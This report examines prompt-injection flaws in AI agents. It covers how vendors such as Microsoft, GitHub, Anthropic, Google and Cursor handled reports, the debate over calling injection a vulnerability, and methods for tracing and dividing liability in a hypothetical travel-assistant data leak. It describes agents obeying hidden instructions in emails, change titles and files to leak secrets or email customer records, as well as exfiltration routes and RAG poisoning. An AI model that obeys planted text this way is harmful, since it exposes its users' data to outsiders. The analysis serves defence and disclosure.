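Microsoft applied this approach to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security found. An outsider could email instructions to an employee, and if Copilot read the email while helping that employee, it could send out confidential data the employee had access to. The attack needed specially designed wording and links, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. The researchers objected that an "underprivileged email" should never have been able to reach privileged data, as TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports.

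Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to Windows Central. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. It then published an advisory that called the flaw "AI command injection" and rated it critical, SecurityWeek reported. Microsoft also gave it an entry in the public CVE catalogue, although customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft classified the flaw as injection, the broad family that includes SQL injection, according to the copy of the entry in GCVE, a vulnerability database.

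Microsoft had good reason to accept the EchoLeak report. It built the application, ran the servers and decided what Copilot could do with an email, so no customer could have fixed the flaw. The case therefore supports the narrower reading of Microsoft's cloud guidance, in which customers only have to limit what Copilot can read. It applies less well to the travel assistant, where several companies hold the roles that Microsoft held alone.

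Microsoft has continued to publish such flaws, including *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, another entry that requires no customer action. In August 2026, Microsoft fixed a Copilot flaw that let attackers combine malicious links with false entries in the assistant's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

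According to TecnetOne, Microsoft also rejected several reports about Copilot because the behaviour affected only the user's own session and gave nobody unauthorised access. Those decisions are consistent with its severity table.

GitHub, the code-hosting company Microsoft owns, has been less predictable. In February, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft had patched a flaw in GitHub Codespaces, an online programming service, that let hidden text in a problem report take control of the Copilot agent. But Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that GitHub refused to fix an injection hidden in a file's name, saying that Workspace Trust, a setting that restricts unfamiliar folders, should deal with it. PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* describes an injection that could run malware without the user's approval. GitHub confirmed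 the finding but called it "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk".

These few cases suggest that a vendor is more willing to accept a report of a flaw in a service it hosts than in a tool that runs on the customer's computer. This is understandable because the customer chooses what to open on that computer, but the customer can't change how the tool responds to what it finds there.

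### Bounties without public warnings

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University hijacked three AI agents that work on code stored at GitHub. Each agent read text that outsiders could write, such as the title of a proposed change, and had access to passwords or keys. The team planted instructions in the text that made the agents reveal those secrets.

The table combines information from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

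| Agent | Where the instructions were | Vendor's response | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a proposed change | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one tool and revised its security documentation | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Problem reports and comments | Added protective instructions to the system prompt | $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | A hidden comment in a problem report | Called it a known architectural limitation | $500 |

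Anthropic paid in November 2025. GitHub first replied that it couldn't reproduce the problem, then paid in March 2026. All three companies confirmed the findings, but none issued a CVE or a public advisory.

Each vendor's position has some merit. Anthropic's instructions warn that its tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and is only for reviewing trusted changes. They recommend a GitHub setting that makes a person approve each outside contributor's change before the tool runs. A team that ignored this advice deserves some of the blame. GitHub's agent started work only after a developer assigned it the problem report, although the developer couldn't see the hidden comment. Google's new instructions probably make the attack harder.

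Guan considers the repairs too narrow. Anthropic blocked a single command instead of limiting the agent to the tools a security review needs. Google left its agent's tools unchanged. In both products, an attacker who found new wording could still try to misuse the same powers.

The lack of public warnings is harder to defend. The Next Web attributes it to there being no established way to disclose flaws in AI agents, since the usual fixes are only partial. But Microsoft had already used the ordinary CVE system for EchoLeak, and a CVE doesn't require a complete fix. Customers also needed a warning more in this case than with EchoLeak, because Microsoft's fix reached every Copilot user automatically, whereas a team that had pinned its agent to an older version had to update it. Security scanners look for known CVEs, so without one they wouldn't have alerted that team.

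For the same reason, the travel company shouldn't treat a clean scan as proof that its suppliers know of no injection flaws. It can ask the software firm for a list of every injection report the firm has accepted or rejected, including those without a CVE.

### Cursor's shared responsibility argument

The security company Mindgard found that Cursor on Windows would run a program named git.exe from a project's main folder. Cursor was looking for Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code, and the project was one of several places it searched. If a developer downloaded and opened a stranger's project containing such a file, Cursor would run the file without warning. Cursor's reasons for rejecting the report would also apply to prompt injection, although this flaw didn't involve an AI model.

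According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, the company reported the flaw on 15 December 2025 and received no substantive reply for a month because an automated invitation to Cursor's bounty programme had failed. HackerOne, the platform that runs the programme, closed the new report as out of scope on 16 January, then reopened it the same day after reproducing the flaw. Mindgard asked for updates through the spring, but Cursor didn't answer, and Mindgard published the details on 14 July.

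Cursor replied the next day in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, saying it operates under "a shared responsibility model for workspace and agent-context inputs". Customers decide which projects, prompts, outside content, MCP servers, rules and tools to bring in, and Cursor provides controls to help them. Its bounty programme generally excludes flaws that depend on something malicious already being among those inputs. Cursor also pointed out that the attack worked only on Windows and only with a file of exactly that name, and that customers could turn on Workspace Trust. It admitted it should have answered Mindgard sooner.

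The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility* treats this as a denial of responsibility. The company's published statement is narrower. It gives Cursor's decision on the bounty but leaves open whether the company would change the product. A vendor may reasonably decline to pay a bounty for a flaw it still intends to fix.

Mindgard accepts that distinction. In *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, it argues that responsibility can be shared only if the software shows users the decisions they are supposed to make. Developers open unfamiliar projects every day to inspect them and don't expect this to run anything. Workspace Trust was off by default, and its restricted mode disabled the AI features that people buy Cursor for. Mindgard also noted that Cursor hadn't shown that the setting would stop this attack. Mindgard sells security testing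 and benefits from the publicity, but anyone can check these points.

Other vendors gave mixed responses to reports of the same kind of flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026). GitHub paid a bounty and then lowered the severity rating. Google agreed that its tool was vulnerable. OpenAI rejected the report on the grounds that an attacker who could replace git.exe would already control the computer, but the reported attack only required the victim to open a downloaded folder. None of the three had released a fix by early June.

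In August, Cursor announced that it had changed how its editor finds Git, so that a planted file no longer runs when someone opens the folder. Customers need version 3.13.25 or later to get the fix. The fix considerably weakens the original argument because, although customers chose to open the folder, only Cursor could change where its editor looked for Git.

The same test works for prompt injection. A customer who connects an MCP server has made a real choice and should answer for it. But the customer shouldn't have to answer for an action they had no chance to see or refuse, such as an agent emailing a file because of hidden text. Unlike the search for Git, prompt injection has no complete fix, so it would be fair to demand limits and approvals that work even when the model is fooled.

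Cursor also left customers without an official record. VulnCheck, another security company, published the CVE three days after Mindgard published, in *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026). A customer complained on Cursor's forum, in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, that the only evidence of a repair was press reports, which most security reviews wouldn't accept. Cursor confirmed the change in its reply and called the criticism fair. A contract can prevent this by requiring the supplier to name the repaired version in writing.

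### The argument over the word "vulnerability"

Vendors that reject injection reports often say that the injection isn't a vulnerability. Some security researchers agree, but draw a different conclusion from it.

Thacker, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that in about 95% of cases, injection is only a way of reaching the real flaw, which is whatever the application lets the model do next. The figure is his estimate from experience as a bounty hunter. In his example, an attacker sends an email to someone whose AI assistant summarises their inbox. The email could contain instructions for any of three attacks:

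- The assistant adds an image to its summary, with the private text inside the image's web address. The user's browser loads the image and so delivers the text to the attacker. The application can prevent this by blocking images from unknown sites.
- The assistant emails the summary to the attacker. The application can require the user to approve outgoing messages.
- The assistant visits a web address that contains the summary. The application can restrict it to addresses that the user supplied.

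All three attacks use the same kind of injection, but each needs its own fix. According to Thacker, some bounty programmes treat such reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection. A programme that did this here might fix only the image problem. It would also pay for only one report, so Thacker has a financial interest in the distinction, but that doesn't make the distinction wrong.

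Vendors have made this kind of repair for years. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Amazon Q for Business that let attackers extract data through links. Amazon stopped the application from displaying links, which blocked that route but left the model as vulnerable to prompt injection as before.

Thacker allows for exceptions. If an AI system reads security logs and raises alarms, an attacker could write a log entry that tells it to ignore a break-in. The harm is the missing alarm, so there is no action to block. Résumé screening can be similar if a hidden instruction raises a candidate's score. In these cases, the injection itself is the flaw, and the remaining defenses are a more resistant model, input filters and human review.

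*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, an essay on the same question, goes further and compares injected prompts to malware. Researchers share new malware publicly so that others can defend themselves. They don't report each piece privately to Microsoft or Apple, because general-purpose computers will always be able to run harmful programs. On this view, a vendor that blocks one prompt and announces a repair misleads its customers, since another prompt will soon work. Private reports should concern flaws in an agent's design, which the vendor can repair.

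The warning about false repairs is sound, and Anthropic's decision to block a single command shows why it matters. The malware comparison is a weaker argument for publishing every working prompt immediately. Security software can recognise a known malicious file, but an attacker can easily reword a known prompt, so publication helps defenders less. Publishing could also expose customers while the vendor is restricting the permission that makes the prompt dangerous. A researcher can avoid most of that harm by reporting the design flaw privately and publishing the prompt after the repair or a reasonable deadline.

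Piao and colleagues describe an approach in which the vendor should pay to fix a flaw that leaks sensitive data, whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. OpenAI, however, argued in its bounty policy that model security problems suit bounties poorly because they aren't separate flaws that it can fix directly. That is a fair reason for a model developer not to pay for every successful prompt, but it doesn't justify an application developer ignoring a tool that can email anyone.

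The choice of word affects who has to act. If the vulnerability is that the model follows injected instructions, the report goes to the model developer, which can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. If the vulnerability is what the application allows, the software firm has to fix it, and can often do so completely. If injection is an accepted risk of using agents, the vendor still has to explain that risk, and the travel company has to decide whether to take it. For the leak of customer records, the software firm should treat the missing limits on its application as the vulnerability.

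### What a report should show

The researcher at the hotel is most likely to succeed if her report answers the usual objections in advance. She should get permission before testing and use invented customer records. Some policies offer "safe harbor", which partly protects researchers from legal action. Piao and colleagues found safe harbor in 67% of policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others.

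| What to show | Evidence from the travel assistant | Objection it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | The instruction was in a hotel's file, and the guest asked only about parking | The user attacked their own session |
| Permission used | The lookup opened another customer's record, and the email tool accepted any address | The model behaved as expected |
| Harm | An invented customer's record reached an outside inbox | There was no effect on security |
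| Success rate | The attack worked in five of 100 attempts, with the model and settings named | Nobody can reproduce it |
| Who can change what | The software firm can restrict both tools in its code | Nobody can fix it |

An attack's success rate matters more than it would for ordinary software. If an attack works 5% of the time and the firm's engineer tries it ten times, there is about a 60% chance that it never works. The engineer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The report should state the number of attempts required, and include the complete prompt and tool calls if the researcher can obtain them.

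A title such as "Assistant can email any customer's record to an outside address" is better than "Prompt injection in travel assistant". It shows the firm which permission to remove, and the firm is less likely to mistake the report for a duplicate.

The main report should go to the software firm, because it can limit the lookup and the email tool. The travel company should get a copy, since it can suspend the assistant, remove the brochure and narrow access to its database. The hotel needs to know that someone altered its file. The connector vendor needs a report only if its tool lacks a setting that the software firm needs, such as a list of permitted recipients.

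The researcher may not know which model the assistant uses, so the firm is better placed to contact the model developer. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward such reports or disclose which AI services they depend on. The travel company's contract could require the firm to forward reports within a fixed time and pass on the reply. If the model developer refuses to act, the firm should record the reason and tighten the assistant's permissions itself.

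## Tracing an incident and dividing the loss

Suppose nobody reports the white sentence in time, and a travel company employee notices that the assistant has been emailing booking records to an unfamiliar address. The companies have to stop the leak, and the evidence they preserve while doing so will affect their later claims against one another.

The investigation has five steps: preserve the full prompt and logs, find the text that changed the model's behaviour, trace how that text entered the application, list the safeguards that failed, and name the owner of each. The Coalition for Secure AI wants companies to ask "which layer's controls failed, and who owns remediation for each?" instead of whose fault an incident was.

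### Stopping the leak without losing evidence

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) directs investigators to make forensic copies before containment (limiting the damage). Taken literally, this would let the assistant keep emailing records while an engineer copied files. The same document calls for containment that doesn't destroy evidence, which is a better rule. Cancelling the email tool's credentials stops the emails without destroying evidence. Deleting the brochure, rebuilding the search database or clearing the assistant's memory can destroy it, so someone should make copies first.

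Investigators need the model's raw output as well as its prompt, because a model may respond differently to the same prompt if it is run again. They should also record who made each copy of these records and who has handled it since. Otherwise, a company facing a large claim could argue that somebody altered the logs.

AI tools can speed up the search, but CoSAI warns that attackers can target them too. An employee who pastes the brochure into an AI assistant and asks what is wrong with it exposes a second model to the sentence in white text, so that assistant should have no tools and no access to other company data.

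### Which records to keep and who has them

CoSAI's incident response framework and shared responsibility framework both list useful records. The table combines the most relevant ones and adds who would likely hold them in the travel example.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Times, accounts and an ID linking events in one session | The order of events | Software firm |
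| Full prompt and version of the system prompt | What the model received and how the application labelled it | Software firm |
| Retrieved documents | Which file contained the instruction | Software firm |
| Model name, version and raw output | Which model followed the instruction | Software firm; possibly the cloud company |
| The model's reasoning, if available | What led to the tool call | Software firm, if the model developer provides it |
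| Tool calls and their parameters | What the assistant looked up and where it sent it | Software firm; connector vendor for delivery records |
| Human overrides and attempts to exceed a limit | Whether a person or a limit could have intervened | Travel company and software firm |
| Database query logs | Which customers' records left | Travel company |
| Edit history of the brochure | Who changed the file, and when | Hotel |

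The edit history is an addition to the two CoSAI lists. Probably only the hotel has it, and many file-sharing services delete old versions after a while, so the travel company should ask for it on the first day.

The software firm holds most of the other records, although it may also have the most to lose from them. CoSAI doesn't fully resolve this conflict. Its incident response framework makes "consumers" responsible for detecting incidents, but that word covers both the software firm and the travel company. Under the shared responsibility framework, the organisation using an agent decides how long to keep its logs, and the platform provider supplies the retention controls.

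A log records what happened, but the companies also need to show what precautions they took beforehand. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) lists this evidence separately. Model developers should have model cards and attack test results, and platform providers should have an independent security audit and a summary of their penetration tests. Agent-framework providers should have documents on how agents behave and how people can override them. For the most autonomous agents, CoSAI also expects regular permission reviews, and tests of the off switch every month or after each deployment. It sets no minimum evidence for a connector vendor or a hotel.

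Storing every prompt is risky because prompts contain customers' data. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests keeping a redacted copy, or a hash with details such as the time, user and model. A hash, which is a short code calculated from the text, can show that a saved prompt hasn't changed, but nobody can recover the text from it. A firm that stores only hashes should keep every version of its documents and templates so that it can rebuild the prompt and check it against the hash.

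Even a complete log may not explain an action. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of methods for tracing agents' actions, notes that a simple log can show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email, without showing whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. The software firm can reduce this problem by recording the source of each value in a tool call when the source is known.

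### From the email back to the brochure

The investigator starts with the email to the stranger and uses the session ID to find the prompt that preceded it. In the travel example, reading the plain text may be enough to find the sentence written in white.

The investigator can confirm that the sentence caused the tool call by rerunning the saved prompt with and without it, using invented records and an email tool that sends nothing. Suppose the model tries to send records in eight of 100 runs with the sentence and in none of 100 runs without it. If the sentence made no difference, the chance of all eight attempts falling in the first group would be less than 1%. The test needs the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

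Next, the investigator compares the hotel's original file, the file the travel company received and the text in the software firm's database. If the sentence is in all three, somebody probably added it at the hotel. If it is only in the database, somebody altered the text after the hotel handed it over, and the hotel has a strong defence.

The companies can then use their table of who owns each input to identify who owned the safeguards that failed. Suppose they find the following.

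| Safeguard | What went wrong | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting only files that a hotel controls | Anyone with a shared link could edit the brochure | Travel company, for accepting it; hotel, for the link |
| Removing hidden text | The program indexed the white sentence with everything else | Software firm |
| Ignoring instructions in tool results | The application labelled the brochure correctly, but the model still obeyed | Model developer |
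| Restricting access to records | The assistant could open all 50,000 | Travel company, for granting access; software firm, for the missing limit |
| Restricting recipients | The email tool accepted any address | Software firm |

CoSAI distinguishes four underlying causes: a design flaw, a badly implemented control, an operational failure and a new attack technique. The cause can change who is responsible. If the email tool had no limit on recipients, the software firm designed it badly. If the tool asked for approval and a travel company employee clicked "yes" without looking at a clearly displayed address, the travel company is responsible for an operational failure.

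CoSAI also recommends a "blameless" review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident, so that people speak openly about what went wrong. Employees may be less open if their words could cost their employer €200,000. The companies can agree on a factual timeline in the review and negotiate separately over who pays.

### Searching millions of documents

Reading the prompt works less well when an attacker has planted several documents in a large database, because some may not have been in that prompt. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a method for finding "poisoned" texts, which an attacker has planted to make the model give a chosen answer. RAGOrigin starts with a user's question and the wrong answer, and it needs access to the document database but not to the inner workings of the model or the search software.

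To narrow down which texts could have caused a wrong answer, RAGOrigin ranks every text by its similarity to the question and divides the list into groups, normally of five. It gives the model the question with one group at a time, and a second model judges whether the response matches the wrong answer. The search stops once half of the groups tested don't lead to that answer. For example, if the first two groups lead to it and the next two don't, the search stops with 20 candidates. Checking only the five texts in the original prompt could miss a poisoned text ranked sixth, which might then cause the same wrong answer after the others were removed.

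**Scoring them.** Each candidate receives three scores:

- *ES* is its similarity to the question, as measured by the search software.
- *SC* is how well a small language model can predict the words of the question from the text.
- *GC* is how well the same model can predict the wrong answer from the text and the question.

The scores have different scales, so RAGOrigin converts each one to the number of standard deviations above or below the candidates' average. The responsibility score is the mean of the three:

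RS = (ES + SC + GC) / 3

A poisoned text with converted scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5 would have a responsibility score of 1.2. A clean text about the same subject might have 0.8, −0.4 and −1.0, for a score of −0.2.

**Separating poisoned texts from clean ones.** RAGOrigin uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the candidates into two groups by score. It labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned, so nobody has to choose a threshold in advance.

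The main tests used five collections of questions, with databases of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts, and nine kinds of attack. The attacker planted five texts for each question. GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, answered the questions, and the researchers collected 100 successful attacks of each kind on each collection. The table compares RAGOrigin with RAGForensics, an earlier method, on two of the collections. Each range covers all nine attacks.

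| Measure | RAGOrigin | RAGForensics |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Natural Questions | 98–100% | 29–98% |
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 97–100% | 22–99% |
| Clean texts wrongly flagged, both collections | 0–3% | 0–6% |
| Poisoned texts missed, both collections | 0% | 0–87% |

RAGForensics uses a language model to judge whether each text is poisoned, and instructions in some of the texts misled that model. RAGOrigin avoids this by measuring probabilities instead of relying on such a judgment. After the researchers removed the texts it flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. RAGOrigin also stayed accurate on a database of 16.7 million texts, on a seventh collection with open-ended questions, and against attacks designed to evade it. Each search took about two seconds on eight powerful graphics processors and cost no more than $0.0004 in model fees.

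These are excellent results, but RAGOrigin can flag a text even if the model made the mistake by itself, which matters in a dispute. This can happen because k-means always produces two groups. To check for it, the researchers ask the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the mistake to the model. This check identified 97% of the ordinary mistakes they collected.

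RAGOrigin also relies on honest reports. A hotel could falsely complain about an answer to get a competitor's brochure removed, so Zhang, Xin and colleagues recommend that a person check each case. They tested RAGOrigin only on single questions, not longer conversations.

RAGOrigin is poorly suited to this leak. The assistant answered the parking question correctly and did harm through a tool call, so there is no wrong answer to search for. The brochure was also a genuine document, relevant enough to rank highly for a parking question. The method would be more useful if somebody had planted false parking information across several files.

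### Tracing methods from 2026

*Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a 2026 survey, sorts tracing methods by whether they identify a passage in the prompt, a whole document or the unauthorised use of a dataset. The passage-level methods it describes include TracLLM, which estimates how much each part of a long prompt contributed to the output. Another, AttnTrace, does this with less computation by using the model's attention, a measure of how strongly the model weighs each part of the text.

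*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, a method for tracing a wrong answer to exact words in a retrieved document. During normal use, the application logs the complete prompt, the output and the position of each retrieved passage. After a wrong answer, RAGCharacter first hides matching text in the prompt and reruns the model. If the wrong answer persists, it hides up to five passages one at a time, then up to five sentences in the most influential passage, and then shorter phrases. Finally, it shortens the chosen phrase by repeated halving.

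Cui and Liu measured how well the flagged characters matched the planted ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across five attacks, the average scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO, a noisier collection. On MS-MARCO, up to 23% of the flagged characters were not part of the planted text. With this method, a hotel could delete one planted sentence and keep its parking details, but someone should read the result before deleting anything.

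**Searching without a complaint.** *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents TRACE, which looks for the planted answer in poisoned documents without knowing in advance what the wrong answer is. A software firm could use such a method before any guest complained. TRACE was faster on average than RAGForensics.

**Starting from a tool call.** The method closest to the leak is *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). An investigator gives it a suspicious action, and it finds the user request that preceded the action. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to work out which document or result led to each tool call. It then checks each call's action, target and any conditions against what the user's request authorised. It traces the unauthorised calls backward and reports an injection if they begin with outside content. Otherwise,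 it treats the action as a possible mistake by the agent.

In the leak, the customer's question about parking authorised a search of the hotel's documents, but not a lookup of other customers or an email to a stranger. AgentTracer would trace the lookup and the email back to the brochure.

The researchers tested it on 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed with 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 normal tool calls. It found the exact point of entry in 565 cases, or 94%. On average, it recovered 90% of the malicious tool calls, and 94% of the calls it listed were malicious. It failed to find the exact point of entry in the other 35 cases, which is enough reason to confirm its result with a rerun before demanding money from anyone. It also needs unaltered logs that include the agent's reasoning, which CoSAI lists only "if available".

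### Why finding the text doesn't settle who answers

Zhang, Xin and colleagues use a "responsibility score" to estimate how much a text contributed to an output. The score does not account for who wrote the text, what that person knew or what anyone had promised to check.

Most of these methods effectively test whether the model would have behaved differently without a certain text. They would identify the white sentence, because removing it would have prevented the leak. But a limit on either recipients or lookups would also have prevented it. Because the methods keep the application fixed and vary or compare only the texts, they can find a bad sentence but not a missing limit, and a company that relied only on their results would always blame the hotel.

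A tracing tool may also correctly trace an incident to a text whose author did nothing wrong. For example, a security article might quote an injected instruction as a warning, and an assistant might follow it.

Tracing still shows which row of the companies' input table applies, whether the application labelled the text correctly, and whether the text arrived before or after a promised check. The companies then have to compare those facts with the duties each accepted.

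### Dividing a €400,000 loss

Suppose the leak costs €400,000 in compensation, investigation and letters to customers. Nobody can find the person who wrote the white sentence, and the hotel and the connector vendor pay nothing. The other companies accept the following shares, which are assumptions for the example and don't come from any legal formula:

- The software firm bears 50%, because it left both tools without limits and didn't remove hidden text.
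- The travel company bears 30%, because it opened its whole database and accepted a file that strangers could edit.
- The model developer bears 20%, because tests showed that its model obeyed such instructions far more often than it had published.

The model developer's share is €80,000, but its contract with the software firm caps its liability at €60,000. The software firm agreed to that cap and is responsible to the travel company for its suppliers, so it must cover the other €20,000.

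| | Software firm | Travel company | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Before the cap | €200,000 | €120,000 | €80,000 |
| After the cap | €220,000 | €120,000 | €60,000 |

The travel company would probably pay the full €400,000 first, because customers claim from it, and then recover €280,000 from the software firm. The software firm would recover €60,000 of that from the model developer and bear the remaining €220,000.

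This assumes that the software firm has no cap of its own. If its contract with the travel company capped its liability at €150,000, the travel company would bear €250,000, the software firm €90,000 and the model developer €60,000. The travel company would pay more than twice as much as it would without that cap, even though each company's fault would be the same.

### Missing logs, insolvency and an ignored warning

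The next table keeps the €400,000 loss and the €60,000 cap, and assumes again that the software firm has no cap of its own.

| What changes | Software firm | Travel company | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €220,000 | €120,000 | €60,000 |
| The software firm lost the logs | €280,000 | €120,000 | €0 |
| The software firm is insolvent, and nobody else can be made to pay | €0 | €400,000 | €0 |
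| The software firm is insolvent, but the travel company can claim the model developer's share directly | €0 | €320,000 | €80,000 |
| The travel company ignored a warning | €140,000 | €200,000 | €60,000 |

Without a log of the prompt, the software firm can't show that it labelled the brochure correctly or which model answered. It can't prove its claim against the model developer, so it has to bear the developer's €80,000 share of the loss. The travel company can still prove its claim against the software firm, because an engineer can inspect the code and see that the email tool had no limit.

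The result depends on who was supposed to keep the logs. If the travel company had insisted on deleting them after a week, it would be fairer for the travel company to bear the €80,000, which would leave it and the software firm with €200,000 each.

Missing logs can also increase the total loss. Suppose only 2,000 customers' records left the travel company, and the logs would have shown this. Without the logs, the company may have to write to all 50,000 customers. At €1.50 a letter, the extra 48,000 letters would cost €72,000, and whoever lost the logs should pay that amount.

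If the software firm is insolvent, the travel company still owes its customers compensation, even if it can't recover the €280,000. The model developer may owe money to the insolvent firm, but that money would normally be shared among all the firm's creditors. Insurance could help, and some countries, including the UK, let a claimant pursue an insolvent company's liability insurer directly.

The travel company might also claim from the model developer. The travel company never agreed to the €60,000 cap, so the cap may not apply, but it has no contract with the developer and would need another legal basis for its claim. If both companies were jointly liable to the customers, some legal systems, including Germany's, would divide the insolvent firm's share between them. If the travel company's own share were 30% and the model developer's 20%, the travel company would bear three-fifths of the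 loss, or €240,000, and the model developer two-fifths, or €160,000.

**An ignored warning.** Suppose the software firm had written to the travel company a month earlier, warning that the hotel's file contained hidden text and asking it to suspend the file, and the travel company had done nothing. In this example, 20 percentage points move from the software firm to the travel company, making their shares 30% and 50%. The software firm's amount rises from €120,000 to €140,000 because it still covers the amount above the model developer's cap.

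The software firm should still bear some of the loss, because it knew about the hidden text and could itself have blocked the file or restricted the email tool. A warning should change the shares if it named the file, explained the danger and reached someone with the authority to remove the file, but not if it was a general notice that AI can make mistakes, which would give the travel company nothing to act on.
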